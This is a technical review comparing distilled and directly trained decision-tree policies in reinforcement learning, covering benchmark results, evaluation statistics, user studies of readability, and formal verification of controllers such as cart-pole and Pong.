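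One of PROPEL's programs shows how readable the result can be. It controls the accelerator with two PID controllers, standard formulas that respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. Both use only the engine speed and have the same coefficients. The program aims for an engine speed of 0.45 when the car is within 0.011 of the middle of the track and 0.39 otherwise, so it drives faster when the car is well centred. The programs also carried over to other tracks more often than the networks did. In 20 tests on a track not used in training, the typical program completed a lap in ten and the typical network in two, though the networks trained on the two hardest tracks couldn't finish laps on those tracks either.

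### Repairing the program by hand

A year before PROPEL, *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis* (Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh, 2018) proposed a loop that also lets a person improve the policy. The loop first turns a network into a readable program. A person or an automatic tool then repairs the program, for instance to satisfy a safety rule, making corrections that would be very hard to make in a network's weights. A new network learns to imitate the repaired program, further training on the reward improves it, and the loop can then repeat.

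One experiment tried part of this loop on cart-pole, where the maximum score was 200. It started with a bad decision tree, which was repaired by hand in two stages. One repair made the cart move in the direction the pole was leaning. A network then imitated each version of the tree and trained on the reward for 25 rounds.

| Starting tree | Tree's score | Network after imitation | Network after training |
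|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 9.3 | 10.6 | 38.7 |
| Partly repaired | 104 | 66 | 79.0 |
| Fully repaired | 200 | 185 | 176.8 |

A network that started from the unrepaired tree needed about ten times as much training to approach the best policy as networks that started from repaired trees. However, the fully repaired tree already had a perfect score, and both later steps made the policy worse. Someone who wanted a readable controller should have stopped at the repaired tree, and Bhupatiraju and colleagues allow users to end the loop early.

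They also assumed that existing methods such as VIPER could convert a network into a program, and never turned a trained network back into a tree. The experiment therefore supports using a readable policy to pass human knowledge to a network, but it does not test whether repeated rounds produce a better readable policy. PROPEL's experiments do test this, but without the human repairs.

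## Comparing the two routes on the same tasks

Two papers compare decision trees trained by both routes on a range of tasks, and their results seem to conflict. Marton and colleagues found that SYMPOL did about as well as distillation on half of their tasks and better on the other half. Vos and Verwer found no overall winner between DTPO and VIPER. Both papers include a task in which the controller must swing up and balance a pendulum, and direct training clearly won on it in one paper and clearly lost in the other. How far such results can be trusted depends on what the experimenters kept equal between the two routes.

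### Making the comparison fair

The size limit alone can determine which route scores higher. On the XOR task, where greedy splitting struggles, VIPER with eight leaves scored only 0.34 on a scale from random to optimal. In Vos and Verwer's later experiment, with 16 leaves, it scored 997 and DTPO scored 1,000. Both routes therefore need to be tested under the same size limit, ideally at several sizes. A limit on leaves is stricter than a limit on depth, because a tree of depth 8 can have from 9 to 256 leaves.

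Distillation also needs a good teacher, and the teacher's score alone may not show whether it is good. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a DQN for MountainCar, where every step before the goal costs one point. Trees of depth 7 or more matched the network or slightly beat it. But the network averaged −154, while the DQN that Ringer and Tokic used on the same task averaged −101, so a tree that matched the weaker network took about 50 more steps to reach the goal than the stronger one. Training records can also reveal a weak teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds's power-grid teacher finished training with an entropy of about 1.40, roughly that of an even choice among four actions. Its students beat it, but a better-trained teacher might have been much harder to beat.

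Distillation uses the simulator twice, once to train the teacher and once to collect records for the student, and a fair comparison of the algorithms counts both. In Vos and Verwer's experiments, VIPER took 10 million steps for the teacher and about 4.7 million for the tree, close to DTPO's 15 million. When planning a project, though, an engineer who already has a good network can ignore the teacher's steps.

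Different random seeds lead to different policies, so each method needs several complete trainings. Extra test episodes can't replace them. If scores vary between trainings with standard deviation σ₁, and between episodes of one policy with standard deviation σ₂, then the standard error of an average over n trainings with m episodes each is

√( σ₁²/n + σ₂²/(nm) )

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points between training runs and 100 points between episodes within a run. Five runs with five episodes each give a mean score with a standard error of 49 points. Increasing the episodes to 1,000 per run only lowers the standard error to 45, but ten runs with five episodes each lower it to 35.

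The scores have to come from the model that will control the machine, after any hardening, pruning or fixing of actions, and they should come from episodes that weren't used to choose that model. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced about 40,000 policies, selected some, and tested those again on 100 new episodes. They averaged only the middle half of the scores so that a few extreme results wouldn't dominate. This works well for comparing typical results, but it leaves out the worst quarter, and someone who can train only one or two models needs to know how bad those scores are.

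### SYMPOL against distilled trees

Marton and colleagues used five control tasks and five small grid worlds. They first tuned the settings of SYMPOL, the neural network and the soft tree with 60 trials per task. They then trained each method five times for a million steps and tested each trained policy on five episodes. For distillation, they recorded 25 episodes of the trained PPO network, usually about 12,500 states, and fitted trees of depth 5 and depth 8. They also ran VIPER on the tasks with a fixed list of actions.

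These are the average returns on the control tasks. In Acrobot, a two-link chain has to swing its tip above a line in as few steps as possible.

| Controller | Cart-pole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Distilled, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Distilled, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
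| VIPER, depth 5 | 457 | −77 | −200 | – | – |
| VIPER, depth 8 | 480 | −75 | −169 | – | – |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
| Soft tree, hardened | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |

The comparison meets several conditions for a fair test. The extra records for distillation add only about 1% to the million training steps. SYMPOL's trees averaged 50 nodes after pruning, against 60 for the distilled trees of depth 5 and 292 for those of depth 8, so its advantage didn't come from larger trees. The networks performed well on all five tasks.

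Marton and colleagues call their distillation method a version of DAgger, but their appendix describes behaviour cloning, which is weaker. This probably wasn't the main problem, because VIPER does collect states the student visits, and it scored about the same.

### What Cohen's d measures

Marton and colleagues also wanted to know how much each method lost between training and deployment. They used Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the scores' spread. Its usual form is

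d = (average trained score − average deployed score) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation, roughly how far a typical score lies from the average of its own group. For a distilled tree, the trained scores belong to the network and the deployed scores to the tree. By convention, a d above 0.8 counts as large.

| Controller | Cart-pole | Acrobot | LunarLander | MountainCar | Pendulum | Average |
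|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 0.000 | 0.104 | 0.370 | −1.035 | 0.468 | −0.019 |
| Distilled, depth 5 | 0.632 | 0.728 | 4.776 | −2.011 | 13.120 | 3.449 |
| Distilled, depth 8 | 1.214 | 0.338 | 8.155 | −1.172 | 4.101 | 2.527 |
| Soft tree, hardened | 4.075 | 0.982 | 2.254 | 0.745 | 7.573 | 3.126 |
| Neural network, unconverted | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.341 | −0.042 | 1.195 | 0.306 |
| Soft tree, not hardened | 0.000 | −0.630 | 0.750 | −0.002 | 0.081 | 0.040 |

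The d value measures the drop in reward relative to the spread of the scores, so a large d doesn't necessarily mean that the tree lost a lot of reward. On LunarLander, the network averaged 256 in the validation episodes at the end of training. The depth-5 tree scored 453 points less, with a d of 4.8, and the depth-8 tree scored 406 points less, with a d of 8.2. Dividing each loss by its d gives a spread of about 95 points for the depth-5 comparison and 50 for the depth-8 one, so the better tree has the larger d because its scores were more consistent. The same thing happened on cart-pole, where the depth-5 tree lost 54 points and the depth-8 tree lost 24, but the depth-8 tree's d is nearly twice as large.

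Averaging d over tasks makes this worse. On MountainCar, the depth-5 tree scored two points higher than its teacher, and in the average this gain offsets more than two-fifths of the 453-point loss on LunarLander.

For SYMPOL, the value is near zero by construction. The tree that training produces is the tree that acts, so the expected scores are the same, apart from any effect of choosing settings on the validation episodes. A tree that always pushed left would do just as well on this measure. The unconverted network and soft tree also average near zero, for the same reason.

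Even so, SYMPOL's average d of −0.019 makes its individual results look steadier than they were. SYMPOL did somewhat better in testing than in validation on MountainCar and somewhat worse on three other tasks, so the positive and negative values nearly cancelled. The absolute values average about 0.40. On Pendulum, the unconverted network's score fell from −169 to −191, although the network itself did not change between the two measurements. That drop gives a d of 1.195, which is conventionally a large effect.

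Reporting the lost return for each task on a fixed scale would be more useful. On cart-pole, random pushes score about 21 and the network scores 500, so the depth-5 tree lost 11% of that range and the depth-8 tree lost 5%, which ranks the two trees correctly.

### LunarLander without a conversion loss

SYMPOL trains its tree directly, which avoids the conversion loss, but on LunarLander it still scored only −57, against 241 for the network. The distilled depth-8 tree scored −150. SYMPOL did better by 93 points, but solving the task requires a score of 200, so an engineer would not deploy either tree.

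The 298-point gap could come from restricting the policy to a small tree or from searching poorly for one. SYMPOL's lander trees averaged 55 nodes, or about 28 leaves. Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree with 32 leaves scored 206 on the version with continuous engine power, which suggests that a tree of roughly this size can land the craft. Most of SYMPOL's gap therefore probably comes from poor search, although the two versions aren't identical.

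Distilled trees can also score much higher than −150 on this task. The VIPER tree in *DiPRL* scored 164, and Ringer and Tokic's tree, with up to 1,024 leaves, scored 233. Scores for distilled lander trees thus differ by about 400 points across papers, more than four times SYMPOL's lead. Some of that difference comes from tree size, but it is still a reason not to treat one paper's distilled tree as representative of distillation.

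### Weak and fragile teachers

On three of the five grid worlds, SYMPOL and the distilled trees scored within 0.02 of each other. SYMPOL was clearly better on the other two, for different reasons. In an empty room with a random starting position, the teacher network scored 0.963 and SYMPOL 0.964, but the distilled depth-8 tree got only 0.845, so distillation had lost performance that a tree could achieve. In the larger of two rooms with a strip of lava, the main problem was the teacher, which scored only 0.760. The distilled tree scored slightly higher, at 0.799, and SYMPOL reached 0.953.

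A teacher can also score perfectly and still be hard to copy. Marton and colleagues repeated the control tasks with A2C, another policy-gradient method, in place of PPO. The cart-pole network again scored 500, as did SYMPOL, but the distilled trees did far worse:

| Cart-pole | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 500 |
| SYMPOL | 500 | 500 |
| Distilled, depth 5 | 446 | 295 |
| Distilled, depth 8 | 476 | 223 |

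They suggest that A2C's policies may be less settled and therefore harder to distil, but want more experiments to confirm this. Green and Sheppard's two cart-pole networks, which scored the same but produced very different students, fit this explanation. A fair test of distillation should therefore use several teachers per task, preferably trained with more than one algorithm.

### DTPO against VIPER on 17 tasks

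Vos and Verwer limited every tree to 16 leaves, trained each method with three seeds, and evaluated the results over 1,000 episodes. They used VIPER to copy a DQN and also trained a PPO network for comparison. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Task | VIPER | DTPO | DQN (VIPER's teacher) | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −87.2 ± 5.0 | −85.4 ± 0.9 | −65.8 | −79.2 |
| Cart-pole | 367 ± 121 | 494 ± 6 | 306 | 493 |
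| Cart-pole, starting with the pole down | 444 ± 18 | 414 ± 52 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 ± 56 | −628 ± 8 | −154 | −149 |
| Blackjack | −23.0 ± 0.1 | −25.3 ± 1.7 | −22.5 | −24.6 |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.15 ± 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Inventory | 9,659 ± 382 | 8,606 ± 410 | 9,658 | 10,153 |
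| 3D navigation | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 49.3 ± 1.4 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Computer network 1 | 1,709 ± 5 | 1,610 ± 64 | 1,708 | 1,676 |
| Computer network 2 | 1,727 ± 130 | 1,678 ± 18 | 1,727 | 1,784 |
| Computer network, tree | 4,843 ± 87 | 5,412 ± 112 | 4,840 | 5,506 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Traffic lights | 28.2 ± 0.8 | 26.3 ± 0.7 | 29.8 | −37.2 |
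| XOR | 997 ± 3 | 1,000 ± 0 | 997 | 488 |

VIPER has the higher average on ten tasks and DTPO on seven. But with only three seeds, most of these differences could be luck, and just six are large compared with their standard errors. VIPER is clearly better on Pendulum and the 12×12 frozen lake, and DTPO on 3D navigation, the tree-shaped computer network, tic-tac-toe, and tiger and antelope.

In three of DTPO's four clear wins, VIPER's teacher, a DQN, failed or did relatively badly. The DQN scored 0 in 3D navigation, and so did VIPER's tree. In tiger and antelope, where a tiger has to catch an antelope on a small grid, the DQN scored 0.19 and the tree 0.27. The PPO network did well on all three tasks, and VIPER might have done much better if Vos and Verwer had distilled that network instead. These wins are therefore better evidence about Q-learning than about distillation.

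Tic-tac-toe provides the table's best evidence for direct training. The DQN teacher scored 0.98, although Vos and Verwer list the task with tiger and antelope as an example of DTPO's usefulness when Q-learning fails. VIPER's 16-leaf tree lost almost a third of that score. DTPO found a tree of the same size that scored 0.86, so the size limit can't explain all of VIPER's loss. Xiong and colleagues call this kind of problem an imitation gap, meaning that the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best unrestricted policy. VIPER may have used up leaves on boards its tree seldom reaches, as it did on the 12×12 frozen lake when it had only eight leaves.

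VIPER's win on the 12×12 frozen lake is also partly due to the choice of learning algorithm. The agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, and a policy-gradient method learns little until that happens. The PPO network, which is trained in a similar way to DTPO, scored only 0.01, compared with DTPO's 0.15. On 11 of the 17 tasks, the better tree and the better network came from the same family, either VIPER and DQN or DTPO and PPO.

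Marton and colleagues cite VIPER's cart-pole score of 367 to support their own finding that VIPER's small trees fall short of a perfect score. But that tree outscored its teacher, which averaged only 306 on a task that many networks solve perfectly, so the low score is mainly evidence that the teacher was bad. Vos and Verwer used the same DQN settings for every task, and tuning them for cart-pole would probably have helped.

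The paper also compares tree sizes on several tasks, keeping the best of six seeds. At 128 leaves, the two methods performed about equally well. On the harder cart-pole task, where the pole starts hanging down, DTPO was better at every size from 16 to 128 leaves, although VIPER has the higher 16-leaf average in the table. Keeping the best of six seeds favors a method whose results vary a lot, as DTPO's did on this task. DTPO also had 25 million steps in this test instead of 15 million. The best scores are more useful to an engineer who can train six times and keep the best tree, while the averages are more useful to anyone training once.

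DTPO typically took between 0.6 and 2.2 hours per task, and VIPER between 3.9 and 8 hours, most of which went to training its teacher. Vos and Verwer hadn't optimised their DQN and VIPER code and expect that both could run much faster, so these times are a poor guide to how long distillation takes in general.

### Opposite results on the pendulum

On Pendulum, SYMPOL beat the distilled depth-8 tree by 531 points, and VIPER beat DTPO by 421. The teachers in both papers were good, so neither result is simply a case of copying a bad network. But the two experiments were quite different:

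| | Marton and colleagues | Vos and Verwer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Any torque up to a limit | Full torque left or right |
| Teacher | PPO network, −191 | DQN, −154 |
| Records for the student | 25 teacher episodes | Repeated rounds that include the student's own states |
| Tree limit for distillation | Depth 5 or 8 | 16 leaves |
| Distilled tree | −1,251 or −854 | −207 |
| Directly trained tree | −323 | −628 |

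Continuous torque can make distillation harder. Suppose the teacher pushes fully left in half of the states a leaf covers and fully right in the other half. A regression tree normally stores the average, which is no push. If the only actions are left and right, the leaf stores one of them and matches the teacher in half of those states.

The number of records probably mattered as well. A Pendulum episode lasts 200 steps, so 25 episodes provide only 5,000 records, and most of those probably show a pendulum that is already upright.

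Tree size can't explain why distillation failed in Marton and colleagues' experiment. The distilled depth-8 trees averaged 388 nodes on this task, while SYMPOL's averaged 56, and VIPER did well in the other paper with at most 31. The limit of 16 leaves doesn't explain DTPO's failure either, because VIPER found a far better tree within the same limit. In both papers, the winning tree shows that a much better tree was available to the losing method, which lost largely because its search didn't find one.

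Ringer and Tokic showed that distillation can work with continuous torque. Their Pendulum tree averaged −207, compared with −174 for its PPO teacher. They fitted the tree to many teacher records and allowed up to 1,024 leaves, so it isn't clear whether the additional records or the additional leaves explain the result. Someone could find out by fitting 32-leaf trees to 5,000 records and then to 500,000.

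### More recent papers and the missing experiment

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 add an independent comparison. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* repeats the SYMPOL results with the same figures. Kohler and colleagues compared both routes in their 2026 cart-pole reproduction and found distillation far more reliable, but their direct method was the one that makes queries before acting, not SYMPOL or DTPO. The 2025 study with 40,000 policies covers only distillation. It found that students almost always matched their teachers on classic control tasks, and that DAgger's repeated data collection beat behaviour cloning.

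Xiong and colleagues tested only direct optimisation, comparing SPOT with OMDT on nine tasks with known probabilities, using trees of depth 3 and an hour of computing time. They report a gain of 506% on one task when SPOT starts from a tree that OMDT found in five minutes. That percentage is large only because the starting value was almost zero. The normalised return rose from 0.0005 to 0.0029, while the best trees on two other tasks reached 1.00. On another task the return rose from 0.05 to 0.64, which is a real improvement. Their table includes no distilled trees, so the results do not show how either tool compares with VIPER on these tasks.

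An experiment that separates the effect of the route from that of the learning algorithm is still missing. On each task, researchers would train one network with Q-learning and another with policy gradients, and distil both with repeated data collection. They would also train SYMPOL and DTPO, and give every method the same leaf limit, total number of steps and amount of tuning. If distilling the PPO network in tiger and antelope gave a score near 1.00, DTPO's advantage there would disappear. If a tree distilled from either network still scored about 0.67 in tic-tac-toe, the case for direct training would be much stronger.

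The comparison could also include trees that are distilled first and then trained directly. DTPO seems well suited to this because each round already starts from an existing tree. Neither Marton and colleagues nor Vos and Verwer tried it, so we don't know whether a good starting tree would have prevented DTPO's poor results on Pendulum or SYMPOL's on LunarLander.

Both papers also use simulators that run millions of steps quickly, and both compare average returns. With a slow simulator, the number of steps each route needs to reach an acceptable score could matter more than the final score. A controller that fails badly once in a thousand episodes can have almost the same average return as one that never does, and Marton and colleagues' 25 test episodes per method would probably include no such failure.

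## Checking the finished policy

A policy with a high average return may still crash on rare occasions or have learned the wrong task. Before deploying a tree, an engineer should check whether people can follow it, what a computer can prove about it, and whether it does what its designers intended. These checks work the same way for distilled and directly trained trees.

### Following the tree by hand

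Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three cart-pole policies: a hardened decision tree, a decision list and a neural network. A decision list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action. For each policy, the participants worked out which action it would take in each of five states, then rated how usable and interpretable it was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them.

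The real gap is probably wider, because Silva and colleagues had made the network much easier to calculate by rounding its weights to two values and removing its curved functions. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The published results include ratings and times but not the share of correct answers. Participants also worked out only single actions, so the study doesn't show whether anyone understood the policy's overall behavior.

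Qian and colleagues planned a study that also records accuracy. They had 50 people infer a decision tree's action in Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone used the same tree, so the design can't show whether another kind of policy would be easier to follow.

### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow and expensive. In the 2025 study of 40,000 distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues instead used the time a program takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. These correspond to the two kinds of simulatability that Lipton suggested.

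The comparison is fair only if every policy has the same form. Software libraries process whole arrays of numbers at once, so a large network can run about as fast as a small one. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python that performs one operation after another. For example, a linear policy for MountainCar becomes three formulas, one per action, and the program takes the action whose formula gives the highest value. The first is

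y0 = 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575

The form in which a tree runs can change its speed without changing how much a person has to read. INTERPRETER, an earlier system that Kohler and colleagues built in 2024, distils a network into a tree and prints the tree as a Python program that people can edit. Programs with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per action, while the same kind of tree took 236 microseconds in a standard machine-learning library.

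After unfolding, trees in the 2025 study were more readable than networks when measured by time per action, but some networks were more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. No type of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of reward and readability on LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong. More readable policies didn't always earn less reward. LunarLander policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and only the simpler policies solved Pong. No policy in the study solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 measurements.

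Kohler and colleagues also tested whether readable policies are easier to verify. They generated 500 random queries per task, each asking whether any state within certain limits leads to an action within certain limits. Verification time fell exponentially as the networks became more readable. They left out trees, which need a different solver whose times would not be comparable. The result is a reason to prefer a small network to a large one, but it doesn't show whether networks or trees are faster to verify.

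Neither measurement reflects what the tests mean. A tree that tests "feature 12" scores the same as one that tests the pole's angle. In one example, a human expert's fertiliser schedule applied 27, 35 and 54 units of nitrogen at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. INTERPRETER's copy of the schedule reproduces all three actions in only a few lines, but it uses tests such as "nitrogen − days since planting < −17.50". Most people would find the expert's schedule much easier to understand.

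People's opinions of a policy are some help in checking it. Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong policy higher for explainability, interpretability and trust than the policies from three other methods. But the raters were all experts and judged policies for only one game, and Kohler and colleagues want to repeat the study with a wider range of people.

### Pruning with a record

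Ringer and Tokic measure a tree's readability by its number of leaves. Removing a test doesn't change the policy if both leaves below it hold the same action. Other cuts can change the policy, so for each batch of cuts they record what they removed and the new return. In one step of the cart-pole pruning, the tree went from eight leaves to six and performed as well as before. On most tasks, return fell gradually as the tree shrank, then dropped sharply below a certain size. An engineer can use the record to pick a tree from just before the sharp drop.

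A reviewer can see which branches were pruned from the tree and how much each cut reduced average return. This record is less informative about rare states because the test episodes may miss them. If a cut changes any action, earlier proofs about the tree no longer apply, so it makes sense to finish pruning before proving anything.

Ringer and Tokic did not run a user study. They accept that the number of leaves may be a poor guide to readability, since a larger tree with clear measurements can be easier to read than a smaller one.

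### Readable models and people's judgement

People who can follow a model don't necessarily make better use of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see its formula.

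Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model and couldn't see its formula. Participants would have done better to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

The main version of the model also added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it predictably overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms by a large amount. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. When they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated every price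 before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

The participants were laypeople judging prices, so engineers inspecting a controller may behave differently. Still, the experiments suggest two easy precautions. Reviewers can write down what the cart should do in several dangerous states before they look at the tree, and whoever presents the tree can point out the unusual states.

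### Turning the tree and the task into a formula

A solver can sometimes rule out failure for all states at once, even though nobody can inspect every one. Someone first has to state the property exactly, for instance that the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright for T steps from any permitted start. The solver also needs the task's dynamics, the equations that give the next state from the current state and action.

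When the pole is nearly upright, the next state is approximately

s′ = As + Ba

Here A is a table of numbers that describes how the cart and pole move on their own, B describes the effect of a push, and a is −1 for left and 1 for right. Take a tree with a single test, which pushes left if the angular velocity ω is at most 0 and right otherwise. For step t, the tree and the dynamics together become

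(ωₜ ≤ 0 and sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ − B) or (ωₜ > 0 and sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + B)

The engineer writes one such line for every step and adds the condition that s₀ is a permitted start. She then adds the opposite of the property, that the pole exceeds 12 degrees at some step. A solver such as Z3 looks for numbers that satisfy all these conditions. If it finds some, they describe a counterexample, a start from which the controller fails. If it proves that there are none, the controller has the property from every permitted start, including untested ones.

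Each additional leaf in a tree adds one alternative to each line. Many neural networks are also piecewise linear, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Long episodes are a problem for both kinds of policy. For example, a tree with L leaves can go through up to Lᵀ sequences of leaves in T steps.

Bastani and colleagues used this method on their three-node cart-pole tree. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and only under the linear approximation.

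### The losing case in toy Pong

The same researchers built a simplified Pong in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to return a ball that bounces off the top and sides. They trained a neural network that averaged the maximum score of 250 over 50 games. VIPER distilled it into a tree with 31 nodes, which also played perfectly.

We can prove that the tree never loses by showing that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed time, because the same argument then applies again. The screen is 20 units high, and the researchers assumed the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps give it enough time to go down and back up.

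Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle moved back and forth and missed it. Bastani and colleagues examined the case and found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action. They added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, and Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also removed the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

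The network did not lose from this position, so distillation had introduced the fault, which a perfect score did not reveal. The network may have had other losing positions, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing, because they could rule out further faults only in the tree.

The case supports Bewley's objection to treating proofs about a student as proofs about its teacher. The student and teacher may differ in the states that determine whether the property holds.

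### Failures that test episodes miss

Ten steps is a short time for cart-pole. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, looked much further ahead with a method called reachability analysis. It follows whole sets of states instead of single episodes:

1. Start with a box that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Cut the box along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece has a single action.
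3. Move each piece forward by one step and draw a new box around the result.
4. Stop if any box extends outside the safe region. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

The new boxes are slightly too large, because a box rarely fits the moved piece exactly. If none of them leaves the safe region, the controller is certainly safe for that many steps. If one does, the controller may have a real fault, or the box may leave the region only because it is too large.

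König and colleagues tested three VIPER trees and three SYMPOL trees, all with an average return of at least 490 out of 500. All six passed the check for ten steps, but none passed for 200, and one passed for only 27. They then found actual episodes in which two of the VIPER trees failed before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts.

At that rate, 1,000 test episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure. An engineer would need about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one. Such a rare failure may be acceptable in some machines, but a real cart would fail often if it often started in that small, dangerous region.

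The other four trees have not been proved safe, but they may still be. For some trees, the verifier ran out of memory before it could finish. Six trees are too few to show whether distillation or direct training produces safer controllers.

König and colleagues also used the counterexamples to retrain SYMPOL trees. They traced each failure back to earlier states and started half of the training episodes there, hoping the tree would learn to avoid the failure. On cart-pole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 64 to at least 93. Retraining from ordinary starting states raised it to at least 85. But the average return fell from 496 to 423, perhaps because the retraining episodes stopped at 200 steps while the return counts up to 500. They could not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps, mainly because of the memory limit.

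The results were better on MountainCar. None of the original trees could be proven to reach the goal within 200 steps from every start. After retraining with counterexamples, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that could, compared with 46 of 60 for retraining from ordinary starts. The average return rose from 84 to 92.

These proofs apply to a mathematical model of the machine. For example, the standard cart-pole equations assume a frictionless track, so a proof based on them doesn't cover a real cart with sticky wheels.

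### Staying up and coming to rest

A controller can have a perfect score and still lack a property that its designer wants. Bastani and colleagues could not get their cart-pole network to bring the pole to rest, although the network and the tree distilled from it both had perfect scores. Neither was *stable*, meaning able to bring the pole and cart to rest at the target position from any start that is close enough. The reward required only that the pole stay up, and a tree that always pushes at full force in one direction or the other can't hold the cart still.

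The tree that they distilled from a classical planner instead had three nodes and a linear formula in each leaf, so its force could shrink smoothly to zero. They proved its stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero when the cart and pole are at rest in the target position and positive everywhere else. This quantity has to fall at every moment while the controller acts, so the state must approach the resting point.

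An optimisation program completed the proof in 3.9 seconds. The proof guarantees stability from any state in which all four measurements are within 0.03 of zero. Cart-pole episodes normally start with measurements within 0.05 of zero, so the guarantee does not cover some of the usual starting states. The proof also relies on a polynomial approximation of the physics.

### Robustness, then and now

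An engineer who doesn't know the dynamics can still check how easily a small measurement error would change an action. A policy is ε-robust in a state if it takes the same action whenever each measurement changes by at most ε. For a tree, she finds the smallest change needed to reach each leaf that has a different action, then takes the smallest of these.

Suppose the pole's angle is 0.02 and its angular velocity is −0.3. The four-leaf cart tree from the start of the report pushes left. It would push right if the angle rose above 0.04, a change of 0.02, or if the angular velocity rose above zero, a change of 0.3. Measurement errors of up to 0.02 therefore don't change the action. The action may still be wrong, since even a tree that always pushes left is robust to measurement errors of any size.

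In 2018, Bastani and colleagues measured robustness in five Pong states. Checking their 769-node tree took just under 2.9 seconds per state. They also trained a separate neural network on the same inputs and checked it with Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's results were also far more precise.

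These times are a poor guide to what is possible with networks now. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists newer tools such as α,β-CROWN, which calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs for a range of inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes an annual contest in which eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. König and colleagues point out that researchers have also used a verifier's counterexamples to repair neural network policies.

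Small networks can therefore now be verified too, though according to the survey, guarantees become harder to obtain as policies grow. Trees still have one clear advantage, since their thresholds divide a box of states exactly into smaller boxes, while the boundaries between a network's actions are usually slanted or curved. But König and colleagues ran into memory problems on cart-pole, which shows that even a tree can be hard to verify over a long episode.

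### Whether the tree pursues the intended goal

A solver checks only the property someone has written down, which may not include the purpose of the task. Marton and colleagues found such a gap in DistShift, a small grid world where an agent must get past lava to reach a goal. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. SYMPOL's tree solved the task consistently, with a return of 0.939 compared with 0.951 for a neural network.

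When the researchers read the tree, they saw that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava. It ignored the goal and reached it only because the wall led there. To confirm this, they moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. They then retrained SYMPOL on layouts with random positions. The retrained agent recognises the goal, walks into it, avoids the lava and solves the varied layouts.

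Marton and colleagues report that neural networks trained on the fixed layout fail in the same way. Moving the goal would have exposed the fault in a network too, but someone would first have had to think of that test, which reading the tree made obvious.

Marton and colleagues doubt that distilled trees can be relied on to show whether a policy uses the goal, because distillation often loses information. On DistShift, however, the distilled trees scored 0.952 and 0.954, so they lost no return. If one of those trees were the controller, a reader could check directly whether it used the goal, just as with SYMPOL's tree.

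Rudin's objection to surrogates would apply to the distilled tree if it were used as evidence about the network. The goal never moves in the training layout, so the tree might test for the goal where the network relies on the wall.

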